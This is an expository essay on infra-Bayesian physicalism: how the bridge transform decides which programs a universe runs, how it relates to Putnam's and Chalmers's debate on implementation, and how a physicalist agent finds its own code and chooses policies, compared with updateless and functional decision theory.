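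A simple machine could produce the probabilities in the example. It tosses a fair coin. On heads, it ignores the program and turns the lamp red with probability 0.4 or amber with probability 0.6. On tails, it runs the program and turns the lamp red if the output is 0 or green if the output is 1. This machine runs the program half the time, and the proofs show that no machine of this kind could produce the same probabilities while running it less often.

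A machine could run the program more often, for instance by always running it and sometimes ignoring the answer. So the probability that the program is running is at least 0.5 and at most 1. If the agent's loss were 10 when the program was not running and 0 when it was, the agent's worst-case expected loss would be 5.

If the lamp had the same probabilities for both outputs, the overlap would be 1 and the weight on "not running" could be anything up to 1. If output 0 always made the lamp red and output 1 always made it green, the overlap would be 0 and the program would certainly be running. Most real machines are close to the second case. For example, a calculator that shows the wrong one of two possible products 1% of the time has display probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) for one product and (0.01, 0.99) for the other. The overlap is 0.02, so the probability that the multiplication is running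 is at least 0.98.

### Why the transform needs Knightian uncertainty

To see whether ordinary probabilities are enough for all this, suppose that a Bayesian agent considers outputs 0 and 1 equally likely, and that the lamp is red either way. Its belief is a single distribution, with 0.5 on (0, red) and 0.5 on (1, red). Nothing physical depends on the program, so the transform should allow for the possibility that the program is not running.

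Let θ be a contribution in the transform, with weight n on α = {0, 1} ("not running"), weight a on α = {0} and weight b on α = {1}. If s replaces every output by 0, the triples with α = {0, 1} or {0} remain, and all their weight moves to (0, red). That pair has probability only 0.5 in the distribution, so n + a ≤ 0.5. Likewise, if s replaces every output by 1, we get n + b ≤ 0.5, so 2n + a + b ≤ 1. If the total weight n + a + b is 1, then n must be 0, so θ cannot give any weight to "not running", even though the program makes no difference to anything.

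The argument extends to any number of programs and any single distribution. For each computational universe y′, we can use the function that replaces everything by y′ to show that the probability of y′ being a member of α is at most the probability that the agent gives to y′. The expected number of members of α is the sum of these membership probabilities over all y′, so it is at most 1. α always contains y, so it has at least one member. If the total weight is 1, then α has exactly one member, and every program is running.

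Kosoy has said that the bridge transform degenerates on Bayesian hypotheses, and that more or less all programs are then always running. The "more or less" is needed because some contributions have missing weight. In the example, the transform allows a contribution that gives 0.5 to (0, {0, 1}, red) and nothing to any other triple. Missing weight adds nothing to the expected loss, so this contribution can affect the worst case only if the loss when the program is not running is more than twice the loss when it is. The limit on the expected number of members also restricts an α with k members to a weight of at most 1/k. Suppose there are ten two-output programs, and all 1,024 computational universes are equally probable. If the physical world contains no information about any of the programs, α has 1,024 members, so its weight is at most 1/1,024. But no program is running either when α contains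 only one universe and the universe in which every program has the other output, and all such pairs together can have a weight of up to 1/2.

Knightian uncertainty removes the problem because the worst-case probabilities of different outputs can add up to more than 1. If the agent is totally uncertain about the output, the two limits become n + a ≤ 1 and n + b ≤ 1, and n can be 1.

Beliefs between these extremes give intermediate results. Suppose the lamp is always red and the probability of output 0 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The limits are then n + a ≤ 0.7 and n + b ≤ 0.7, so a contribution with total weight 1 can give at most 0.4 to "not running". This maximum always equals the width of the interval, so the agent can consider a program idle only to the extent that it leaves the probability of the output unspecified.

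Guessing can therefore make a program seem more likely to be running than the evidence justifies. Suppose an agent uses rough evidence to narrow the probability from between 0 and 1 to between 0.3 and 0.7. It has learned nothing about the lamp, but among contributions with total weight 1, the lowest probability that the program is running has risen from 0 to 0.6.

In the limiting case, a hypothesis is certain of a computation's result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that a belief about manifest facts cannot contain the knowledge that 7×9 is 63 "without 7×9 getting computed somewhere". Kosoy accepts that, on this theory, the universe is always running 2+2. That is reasonable if the universe contains an agent that knows the sum, since the agent's memory is a physical trace of the answer. It is stranger for a hypothesis about an empty universe, where 2+2 would still be running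 unless the hypothesis itself left the sum open.

### What the transform preserves

Kosoy and Appel say they justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties. They add that they did not originally arrive at it by reading the second condition as a test of physical differences.

The bridge transform does not change what the agent already believes. If we drop α from every contribution in Br(Θ), we get back exactly Θ. Taking s to be the function that maps every y to itself shows that we get nothing outside Θ. To show that we get everything in Θ, we attach α = {y} to each pair (y, x) in any of its contributions. Any replacement for y then lies outside α, so the procedure deletes it, and what remains is never more than the original contribution. The transform therefore only adds a belief about manifest facts. The same construction shows that the transform always allows for every program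 to be running, so it can never establish that a program is not running.

If α contains everything that the physical world reveals about programs, applying the transform again should add nothing. To test this, we discard the physical states and treat α as the physical state. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* shows that the second transform gives the same manifest facts as the first. The new set cannot have members outside α, because the first transform never paired α with a computational universe outside it. The new set can be as large as α, because exchanging y for any other member of α turns one contribution in Br(Θ) into another. In the lamp example, the largest weight on "not running" is 0.5 after each transform.

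The agent gets the same result whether it makes an assumption about a program's output before or after applying the bridge transform. For example, to assume afterward that a program outputs 0, it removes every computational universe in which the program outputs something else, both as a candidate for y and as a member of α.

An agent can also leave out any program whose output follows from the outputs of others. Suppose one program computes 7×9 and another reports whether the product is odd. If the hypothesis contains this connection, the agent can apply the transform to the first program alone and work out the second afterwards. Whenever the first is running, the second also counts as running, even if no machine executes its code, because in this theory whether a program runs depends on which answers leave a physical trace.

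### More information gives more manifest facts

When an agent rules out some of the contributions in Θ, the transform gives a result at least as informative as before, because a contribution that passes the second condition for a smaller Θ also passes it for a larger one. Suppose an agent sees no link between the product 7×9 and the number on a calculator's screen, so that all four combinations of 56 and 63 are possible. Each display is then compatible with α = {56, 63}. If the agent learns that the calculator is reliable, it rules out the two mismatched pairs. The largest possible α for each display shrinks to a single product, and the multiplication is certainly running. With the 2025 transform, ruling out contributions can give a less informative result.

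The maximum weight on "not running" also depends on how much detail the agent uses to describe the physical world. Suppose a coarser description of the lamp has only two states, "amber" and "not amber". The probability of "not amber" is 0.7 if the output is 0, and 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 if the output is 1. The two distributions are identical, so the weight on "not running" can be as high as 1. The finer description, which distinguishes red from green, lowers the limit to 0.5.

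A coarser description can hide a difference but can never create one. This is also why Kosoy and Appel made the transform set only a lower limit on which programs are running. A closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on further programs. If the transform had already ruled those programs out, the closer look would contradict it instead of adding to it.

Some details of the state don't affect the limit. Suppose that a fly lands on the left or right half of the lamp with equal probability, whatever the colour and output. Red then splits into two states, each with probability 0.35 if the output is 0 and 0.1 if it is 1. The smaller probabilities, 0.1 for each state, still sum to 0.2, so the limit doesn't change. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves this for any detail that depends on programs only through the coarser state. An agent can therefore add any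 amount of irrelevant detail to its description of the world without making more programs run.

With finite sets, a small change in the hypothesis produces only a small change in the transform. With a continuous set of physical states, a small change in the hypothesis can make the transform jump. Suppose a pointer rests at 0 if the program outputs 0, and at d millimetres if it outputs 1. For every d above 0, the two positions are distinct and the program is certainly running. If d is exactly 0, the program need not be running. Random error in the pointer removes this jump. If the error spreads each position evenly over one millimetre, the two ranges overlap by 1 − d millimetres for any d up to 1, so the overlap changes gradually with d. Kosoy and Appel expect a weaker kind of continuity to hold even without such error.

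### Mixing hypotheses can hide a running program

Suppose that a screen shows either 0 or 1. One hypothesis is that it shows the output of a program. If we write the output followed by the display, this hypothesis is total uncertainty between 00 and 11. Another hypothesis is that someone has crossed the wires and the screen shows the opposite of the output, which is total uncertainty between 01 and 10. Under either hypothesis, the program is certainly running, because the output can be worked out from the display.

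Now suppose the agent mixes the two hypotheses in equal parts. It can combine 00 from the first with 01 from the second, which gives an output of 0 and a display that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Combining 11 from the first with 10 from the second gives an output of 1 and the same odds for the display. The display can therefore have the same distribution whatever the output is, and the weight on "not running" can be 1.

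Mixing can lose information in this way, but a mixture of the two transforms is always at least as informative as the transform of the mixture. This is because the second condition involves only sums, so if each contribution satisfies it for its own hypothesis, their mixture satisfies it for the mixed hypothesis.

The loss occurs because the physical state does not include the wiring. If we expand the description to four states, "0 with straight wires", "1 with straight wires", "0 with crossed wires" and "1 with crossed wires", no state belongs to both hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves that in such cases the order of mixing and transforming makes no difference.

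An agent's prior covers many hypotheses, each with its own vocabulary for physics. Kosoy and Appel apply the transform to each hypothesis separately, discard its physical states, and then average the results using the prior's weights. Uncertainty about which hypothesis is true therefore doesn't hide the programs that run under each of them. But the method cannot restore a link that is missing within a single hypothesis. If a hypothesis treats the wiring as a random event and leaves it out of the physical state, the program may count as idle.

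These properties make the definition more credible, but they do not show that it is the only reasonable one. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists proving uniqueness as an open problem. The aim would be to list the properties a bridge transform should have and prove that exactly one operation has them all.

### Partial and entangled facts

α can contain facts that a list of running programs, though convenient, cannot express. Some of these facts concern a single program with more than two possible outputs. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2, and a light comes on unless the output is 0. If the light is on, α is {1, 2}. The physical world then rules out 0 but does not determine whether the output is 1 or 2, so the program is only partly running.

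*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of a man who is not attracted to men and hates getting wet. He can conclude that he would dislike being kissed by a man in a thunderstorm without anyone simulating his brain in detail. Every member of α then gives an unpleasant response, but the exact response differs from member to member. Only a physical trace of the exact response would mean that the full program was running.

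Other facts link several programs. Suppose a screen shows only whether the outputs of P and Q are the same. If it shows "different", α is {01, 10}. Neither program is running, since the members of α differ on both outputs. But the physical world does contain a fact about the two together, so anyone who later learns P's output can infer Q's. Kosoy and Appel call such programs entangled, the word they also use for links between programs and physics.

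For two programs with two outputs each, α can be any of 15 non-empty sets. In nine, each program either has a definite output or is completely open. The other six contain an entangled fact. Two of these come from the screen that compares the outputs, and the other four each rule out one combination. For example, an alarm that sounds if at least one program outputs 1 rules out 00 when it sounds. α is then {01, 10, 11}, and neither program is running. If the alarm stays silent, α is {00}, and both programs are running.

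Whether one program runs can also depend on the output of another. Suppose a machine runs P first. If P outputs 0, the machine runs Q and displays Q's output, and if P outputs 1, it displays "stop". When the display is "stop", the largest α is {10, 11}, so P is running and Q need not be. When the display is 0 or 1, α is {00} or {01}, and both are running. P is running in every case because its output determines whether the machine continues.

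*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves a general version of this for beliefs about manifest facts. Suppose that, according to such a belief, Q runs if and only if P outputs 0. If some α contained both a universe in which P outputs 0 and one in which P outputs 1, the belief would have to allow either to be correct, with the same α. But α alone determines whether Q is running, so Q would be running in both cases or in neither, which contradicts the assumption. Every α must therefore determine whether P outputs 0. If P has only two possible outputs, this means that P is running. If it has more, P may be only partly running, because the machine depends only on whether the output is 0.

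## Is there a fact about which programs run?

The bridge transform assumes that physical facts determine whether a program is running. Some philosophers deny this. They think we can interpret any object as running any program, so the answer depends on the interpreter rather than the object.

### The rock and the wall

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this view in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) sets it out and replies to it. The example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. We can therefore call its condition in the first minute s1, in the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. If we define a as "s1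 or s3 or s5 or s7" and b as "s2 or s4 or s6", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

The same method works for any finite-state automaton without input, which is a machine with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for which state follows each one. If running the right program is enough to have a mind, then the rock has a mind. Putnam concluded that a theory of the mind cannot be based on computation. John Searle argued in 1990 that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

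Chalmers replies that a machine's rules also cover what it would do in situations that never arise. A physical system implements an automaton only if it would move from any state corresponding to P to a state corresponding to whatever follows P. The rock does not satisfy these conditions, called counterfactuals, because slightly different surroundings would have changed its sequence of states, and nothing in the rock corresponds to rules that the machine did not use during those seven minutes.

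This requirement is too weak on its own. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which steps through its states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the sequence reliable, and the other dial settings provide extra sequences to match with the machine states that the actual run never reaches. The rock then implements every automaton that takes no input. To implement automata that take input, it also needs a record of all past inputs. A device that always outputs zero, if it has a dial and such a record, counts as implementing a machine that tests each number for primality and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

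Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and must change in the right way for every combination of the other parts. A system could fake this only if every region recorded the earlier states of all the others, so the system would grow at each step by a factor equal to the number of parts. With three parts, it would be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps, which is impossible for a rock. He admits that such a system would still wrongly count as implementing the automaton if it could exist, and he leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

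On this account an object can still run many programs at once. Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, argues that one system may implement several complex automata simultaneously, and so might have several minds. Chalmers accepts that a computer running two AI programs could have two minds. He only insists that an observer can choose which program to describe but doesn't determine which programs the computer runs.

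Other critics reject the use of counterfactuals altogether. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker form of Putnam's result: over a limited period, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton executing a program. If minds depend only on what actually happens, this again implies that a rock can think. Tim Maudlin raised a related puzzle in 1989. Suppose part of a computer sits idle throughout some conscious experience. Disconnecting that part changes what the computer would have done in other circumstances, and so changes which automaton it implements. But Maudlin found it implausible that this could change the experience.

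### How the bridge transform compares

Kosoy and Appel do not present their definition as an answer to Putnam, so the comparison here is ours. The bridge transform and Chalmers's account both use counterfactuals. Chalmers varies the physical state of a system and asks what the laws of nature would make it do next, whereas the transform varies the output of a program and tests whether the hypothesis would still allow the same physical world. Putnam's argument depends on the freedom to choose how to match physical states to machine states, and the transform does not need such a matching.

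Suppose an agent knows only that 7×9 is 56 or 63, and that a rock sits on a table. If the rock would be the same whichever product were correct, then α can be {56, 63}, and the multiplication need not be running. Someone could write a codebook in which the rock's state at 12:06 means "63", but they would have to work out the product to write the correct entry. The codebook would then be a physical trace of the answer, and the universe would be running 7×9 because of the codebook, with or without the rock.

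In another respect the transform is more lenient than Chalmers. For him, a videotape of his life is not a cognitive system, even if it goes through the same sequence of states, because it could not respond to anything new. The transform treats a program with each possible input as a separate program. If a tape records how someone's brain responded to certain events, and would have been different if the responses had been different, then the brain's program is running on those inputs, even though the tape contains no responses to events that never happened. Likewise, Maudlin's puzzle does not arise in this form, because disconnecting an idle part leaves all the traces of the actual outputs in place.

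Physics no longer determines the counterfactuals. The ones Chalmers uses are lawful in the same way as gravity, which acts on any two masses under any circumstances. But no law of nature determines what a calculator would display if 7×9 were 56, because 7×9 could not be 56, so the hypothesis has to supply the answer. The definition allows a hypothesis in which the rock's atoms would have vibrated differently if the product had been 56. Under that hypothesis, the rock is running the multiplication. Nobody could refute it by examining the rock, because it predicts the actual vibrations from the actual product.

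Only the prior can count against such a hypothesis, because an arbitrary link between arithmetic and a rock takes many bits to write down. Some of Putnam's critics similarly object that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a natural physical state. Chalmers doesn't use this objection, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. The physicalist agent needs a very similar distinction, but the simplicity prior that would provide it does not yet exist.

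*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to a toy quantum system, suggests how links between programs and physics might arise without anyone writing them in. Some of the programs under consideration could calculate physical quantities, for example by checking whether the eleventh decimal digit of some quantity in a quantum field theory is 7. The hypothesis would use these programs' outputs to specify its physics. An agent's program would be linked to the world because the agent arises in that physics. The paper calls this a "theory of origin" and proposes to measure how contrived a link is by comparing the complexity of the agent's code with that of the physical hypothesis. So far, this is only an informal sketch.

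### Does the answer depend on what the agent believes?

Kosoy and Appel raise a further objection themselves. As with 2+2, any fact about programs that is certain under a hypothesis counts as manifest. But a hypothesis seems to describe what some agent believes, so which programs the universe runs would depend on that agent's beliefs.

Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the universe. Once it learns the hypothesis, its memory contains the fact, so the fact is physically present. A second agent that knows the first is a rational physicalist must agree that if the first agent learns the hypothesis, the fact is manifest. They conclude that there is "possibly" a sense in which manifest facts are objective.

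The reply works when the agent's memory depends on the truth. Suppose Ann multiplies 7 by 9 and remembers 63. If the product were 56, she would remember 56. Bob does not know the product, but he can agree that Ann's memory depends on it. Now suppose Ann's designer guessed the answer and built 63 into her memory. Ann is just as certain as before, so on her hypothesis the multiplication is running. But Bob knows how she was built and expects her memory to contain 63 whatever the product is, so on his hypothesis the multiplication need not be running.

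The reply also does not cover hypotheses that an agent considers but has not learned. In the empty universe where 2+2 still counts as running, there is no memory to hold the answer.

With the 2021 transform, Ann and Bob do not strictly contradict each other. The transform sets only a lower limit on which programs are running, so Bob's conclusion leaves room for Ann's. The 2025 transform can lead to a contradiction. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes a case with two computational universes and a single physical state. An agent that is totally uncertain about which computational universe is correct concludes that physics has no connection with the computation, and therefore that the computation is not running. An agent that is certain of one of them concludes that it is running. The two agents are in the same physical world and differ only in how much mathematics they know.

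Kosoy hopes to prove that physicalist agents in the same universe will come to agree. The economist Robert Aumann showed that agents with the same prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Kosoy told Filan that Cartesian agents do not really share a prior, since each one's prior is about its own observations, but that physicalist agents could. The conjecture's main use would be to protect agents against simulation attacks. Even if it is true, it would show only that agents that start from the same prior would come to agree on manifest facts, not that those facts are independent of any prior.

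One of the theory's developers seems to accept some dependence of this kind. In a review posted beneath *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, this developer renames the theory Formal Computational Realism. On this view, the universe contains the 700th digit of pi if someone has calculated it, and such information is fundamentally all there is. But the developer also describes the bridge transform as taking a physical theory and an agent's knowledge of logical facts, and producing what the universe computes "from the perspective of the agent". Mathematics therefore determines the answer for a given hypothesis, but the physical world alone does not determine which hypothesis to use.

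### Is there only one right definition?

Two people who share a hypothesis could still disagree about how to define the transform. The 2021 definition tests every function s from Γ to Γ, and *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says this "doesn't feel fully principled". Each member of Γ assigns outputs to programs, but most of these functions don't treat the programs separately. For three programs with two possible outputs each, only 4³ = 64 of the roughly 17 million functions change each program's output independently of the others. One of the remaining functions, for example, changes the first program's output only if the second outputs 1 and the third outputs 0. It is hard to see why a test of which programs the universe runs should involve such functions.

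If a hypothesis is total uncertainty about a list of pairs, the 64 functions give the same result as all 17 million, because they include the functions that map every computational universe to a single one, and these are enough to test every exchange. If the hypothesis contains probabilities, the results can differ. The quantum paper mainly relies on there being some function that takes any given computational universe to any other, so its theorems might still hold under a narrower definition.

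*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls for a uniqueness proof, which would settle such doubts by either supporting an existing transform or leading to a better one.

Anyone who writes down axioms for the transform will have to choose between letting it establish that a program is not running and ensuring that it never adds possibilities when the agent learns more. Suppose a transform never adds possibilities in this way, leaves the agent's original beliefs unchanged, and treats any fact that a hypothesis is certain of as manifest. Take an agent that is totally uncertain whether a program outputs 0 or 1. If it became certain that the output is 0, the program would have to be running. Since learning more cannot add possibilities, the agent must already have allowed for the program to be running when it was uncertain. The transform could therefore never establish for this agent that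 the program is not running, whatever the physical world was like. The 2021 transform has all three properties, so it has this limitation. The 2025 transform can establish that a program is not running, but learning more can then add possibilities.

### When a simulation counts as the real thing

Even if there is a fact about which programs run, a physicalist agent also assumes that no other physical facts matter in themselves. Its loss depends on the correct computational universe y and the manifest facts α, but not on the physical state x. Kosoy told Filan that anyone who adopts the theory is committed to computationalism, the view that "there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing".

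Filan tested this with two worlds. World A runs on quantum mechanics and contains a computer that simulates a classical world. World B runs on classical mechanics and contains a computer that simulates a quantum world. Someone might want there to be chairs if the real physics is classical, and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent cannot have this preference, because its loss function cannot distinguish the two worlds. Strictly, the loss function cannot distinguish them only if the same facts about programs are manifest in both. If the quantum history in world A is much longer than the one simulated in world B, the agent could prefer one world to the other, but it still could not care which physics is the basic one.

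Kosoy suggests that some people will find this liberating. Most of us would care just as much about trees and happy people if we discovered that the world was made of strings instead of quarks. A computationalist takes the same attitude to simulations, and so never has to decide whether our world is a simulation.

A critic can agree about strings and quarks and still deny that a simulated person is a person. In Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program's instructions. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Chalmers replies that there are two computations in the room, one in the person's brain and one in the marks on paper, and that we should expect a mind for each. The bridge transform would also count both programs as running. But Searle's conclusion could still be true if both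 programs run. A reader's comment on the review of the quantum paper makes a similar point, that "drinking the wine is not reading the label", even if both carry the same information.

Chalmers calls his account of implementation the easy half of the problem. The harder half is to show that minds arise from the properties a computational description captures, which he considers plausible but not obvious. Kosoy and Appel adopt computationalism without arguing for this second half. They do so because an agent whose values referred directly to physical states would need a bridge rule to find what it values in each new theory of physics. This explains why the assumption is useful to them, but it would not persuade someone who thinks a simulated person feels nothing.

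## How the agent finds itself and chooses

A physicalist agent finds itself in a universe by looking for places where its own source code runs, so it needs a complete copy of that code.

### How a program can contain its own code

It may seem that no program could contain a copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Programmers avoid this regress with a trick called quining. Chandra, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes*, define a quine as a deterministic program that prints itself. Here is one in English:

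Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. They use the quoted phrase twice, once to reproduce the command and once for the quotation. A program can reproduce its own text in the same way and then use it as data instead of printing it.

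Chandra and colleagues also describe a "gauguine", a probabilistic program that infers its own source code through repeated guesses. Kosoy and Appel's agent does not have to guess its code, G, which is an exact piece of text. G(h) is the action it returns on a history h. If there are more actions than a single program can have outputs, several programs together produce G(h). For example, eight actions require three programs with two outputs each, one program for each binary digit.

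### What it means to see a red room

To explain the search to Filan, Kosoy used the example of an agent that is about to enter a room and will then lift its left or right hand. The agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that the room will be red. It considers its own code with "red room" as the input, and assumes first that the output is "left" and then that it is "right". If the hypothesis describes a different physical world under each assumption, then under that hypothesis the universe runs the agent's code on that input, which is what it means in this theory for the agent to see a red room.

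Suppose the room can be red or green. Then there are two programs, G(red) and G(green), and Γ has four members, LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is the output for red and the second is the output for green. If a single robot enters a red room and lifts its left hand, α can be {LL, LR}. Only G(red) is running, so the agent should expect to see red. If a second robot with the same code enters a green room and lifts its right hand, α is {LR}. Now both programs are running, and the agent sees red in one place and green in another.

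The agent finds itself through the physical effects of its decisions. If someone ties the robot's arms to its sides, the decision still changes the currents in its processor, so the agent can find itself in any description of the world that includes the processor. A description that covers only the positions of the robot's hands would be the same for both outputs, so the agent might not find itself in that description.

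### The decision rule

To choose a policy, the agent does the following.

1. It transforms each hypothesis, drops the physical states and mixes the results by the prior. Call the mixture, which is a belief about pairs (y, α), Λ.
2. For each policy π, it keeps only the contributions in Λ that give no weight to pairs inconsistent with π.
3. It finds the largest expected loss among the remaining contributions, and chooses the policy for which this number is smallest.

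If C(π) is the set of pairs consistent with π, the loss of a policy is

Lpol(π) = max over θ in Λ with no weight outside C(π) of Σ θ(y, α) L(y, α).

Weights are never negative, so a mixture gives a forbidden pair zero weight only if every one of its parts does. A policy's loss is therefore the average of its worst-case losses under each hypothesis, weighted by the prior. This makes small examples easy to work out by hand.

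The agent chooses a whole policy in advance and never revises its prior. Kosoy told Filan that the formalism is "actually updateless", but that in practice the agent behaves as if some hypotheses had become more likely. Suppose the agent gives 0.6 to the hypothesis that the room is red and 0.4 to the hypothesis that it is green. The part of its policy for a red room normally affects the loss only under the first hypothesis, because the universe runs the agent's code on that input only if the room is red. The agent therefore chooses that part as if the room were certainly red, as a Bayesian would after seeing a red room.

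### Which copies the policy governs

The second step requires a definition of consistency with a policy. On the obvious definition, which Kosoy and Appel call naive, a pair (y, α) is consistent with π if the agent's code follows π on every history. That is,

G_y(h) = π(h) for every history h,

where G_y(h) is the action that the code outputs on h according to y.

This makes the agent responsible for everything that runs its code, including a simulation that someone starts with false memories. Suppose an agent can press a test button, look at a light, and then go left or right. It gives equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, the light is reliable and turns green, and going left then has a loss of 0 and going right a loss of 1. Under the second, someone starts the code with a false memory of pressing the button and seeing green, and nobody ever runs it from the beginning. That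 person causes a loss of 5 if the agent goes left and 0 if it goes right.

| Definition | Loss of going left after green | Loss of going right after green |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Fair | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 |

With the naive definition, the agent goes right and the test is useless. More tests would not help, because someone could just as well start the code with memories of a hundred tests. The agent therefore cannot rely on its memory, so it cannot learn from experience.

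Kosoy and Appel's alternative, the fair definition, requires the code to follow π only on real histories. A history h is real for a given pair (y, α) if it meets two conditions.

1. At every earlier step of h, the universe ran the code on the history up to that point, and the code chose the action that h records. Formally, every member of α gives that action.
2. The agent's computer told the truth throughout h. Kosoy and Appel assume that the agent can run programs on a computer and read the results, and these results must match the outputs in y.

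Under the second hypothesis in the example, the universe never runs the first step, so the memory of pressing the button is not part of a real history. The agent's policy does not determine what the simulation does, and the hypothesis does not specify it either. The worst-case loss is therefore 5 whatever the agent plans, so the hypothesis does not affect the choice. The agent goes left, as the light suggests.

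The first condition also excludes memories of an action that the code would never have taken. Sleep and general anaesthesia do not break a history, because Kosoy requires logical rather than physical continuity. The next input must continue the same sequence of actions and observations, but the gap can be any length, and the earlier steps can have run on a different machine. A simulator can therefore create a real history by running the code through the whole sequence from the first step, even if every room it shows the agent is fake. Under the fair definition, the agent can trust its memory of what it saw, but it cannot assume that it lives outside a simulation.

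Under the second condition, if a hardware fault makes the computer report that 7×9 is 56, the policy does not govern anything the agent does afterwards in a universe where the product is 63. This is a drawback because a real robot would go on acting after such an error, and the theory does not specify what it should do.

Kosoy and Appel call the fair definition tentative. Their one supporting result so far is that a policy's instructions make no difference for impossible histories, meaning those in which the agent has already departed from the policy. If a pair is consistent with π and h is a real history, every earlier stage of h is also real, so the code followed π there. The code also chose the actions that h records, so h contains only actions that π prescribes. They have not yet proved that an agent using the definition will learn.

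### Updateless and functional decision theory

The decision rule combines two older ideas. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, which it never updates. In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced in 2017, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs.

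Newcomb's problem shows how the physicalist agent finds itself and chooses. A Cartesian infra-Bayesian agent needs a special hypothesis that excluded false predictions. If Omega predicts a physicalist agent by running its code, the prediction and the action are outputs of the same program, so they agree in every computational universe. If the agent's policy is to take only the first box, then Omega has put the million dollars there in every remaining possibility.

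Functional decision theory requires the agent to suppose that a program has an output it may not really have. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under such an impossible supposition, and that they present this as the theory's main open question. Kosoy and Appel do give a rule: to keep the contributions that give no weight to other outputs. But much of the difficulty remains in the hypotheses that supply those contributions.

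Schwarz also asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A, which is an ordinary possibility, since some possible agents do choose A. A physicalist agent could not easily do this, because it finds itself by its exact code. An agent that chose differently would have different code, and that code might not run anywhere in the universe.

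Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) independently supports the worry about learning. In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An updateless agent pays, because the policy has an expected gain of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. If the coin lands tails and Omega returns every week with the same offer, based on the same toss, the calculation never changes. The agent therefore keeps paying forever for the sake of the heads outcome, even though it has known since the first week that the coin landed tails.

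In another of Demski's examples, the agent's prior assigns a 50% chance to living in Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward agents that update on evidence in the ordinary way. An updateless agent on Earth then refuses counterfactual muggings because the lizards would reward that policy, even though Lizard World does not exist. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior will contain many such strange worlds. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an encyclopedia entry that Demski last edited in May 2026, says that updateless decision theory "in some senses, does not learn".

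The fair definition removes only some of these cases. If the lizards start the agent's code with a memory of life on Earth, the remembered history is not real and the agent can ignore them. But if they run the code through a whole simulated life on Earth, every step is real and the agent is still responsible for the result. The same is true of the weekly mugging if Omega simulates every week in order.

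Demski proposes a more drastic remedy, in which the agent would stay updateless about recent evidence but eventually update on each piece of it, and so would eventually stop paying Omega. An imaginary opponent in the essay objects that such an agent would have an incentive to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would not rewrite itself too, and that an agent with a broad, ignorant prior probably would.

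### How existence becomes evidence

Suppose the agent's code outputs "left" or "right". Under hypothesis A, with prior probability 0.3, the physical world records the action, and the loss is 1 for left and 0 for right. Under hypothesis B, with prior probability 0.7, the universe contains no agent and is the same whatever the code outputs, so α can be {left, right} and the code need not be running. The agent counts hypothesis B as a loss of 1.

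| Policy | Loss under A | Loss under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |

B adds 0.7 to both totals, so it does not affect the choice. Although B is more than twice as probable as A, the agent acts as if A were certain. This is what Kosoy meant by saying that an agent can more or less ignore a world in which it does not exist.

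An intermediate case shows how the agent's existence works as evidence. Suppose that hypothesis A now has a probability of only 0.1, B has 0.5, and C has 0.4. Under C, the agent's code runs with a probability of 0.1, because minds like the agent's seldom evolve. If it runs, going left has a loss of 0 and going right has a loss of 1. Going right has a total loss of 0 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and going left has a total loss of 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.96. So the agent goes right, even though C is four times as probable as A.

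The weight of a hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the agent's existence under that hypothesis. This weight is 0.1 for A and 0.04 for C. A Bayesian who treated "I exist" as an observation would use the same weights. A theory such as evolution therefore gains influence by making the agent's existence likely, whereas a Cartesian agent's theories cannot gain influence this way.

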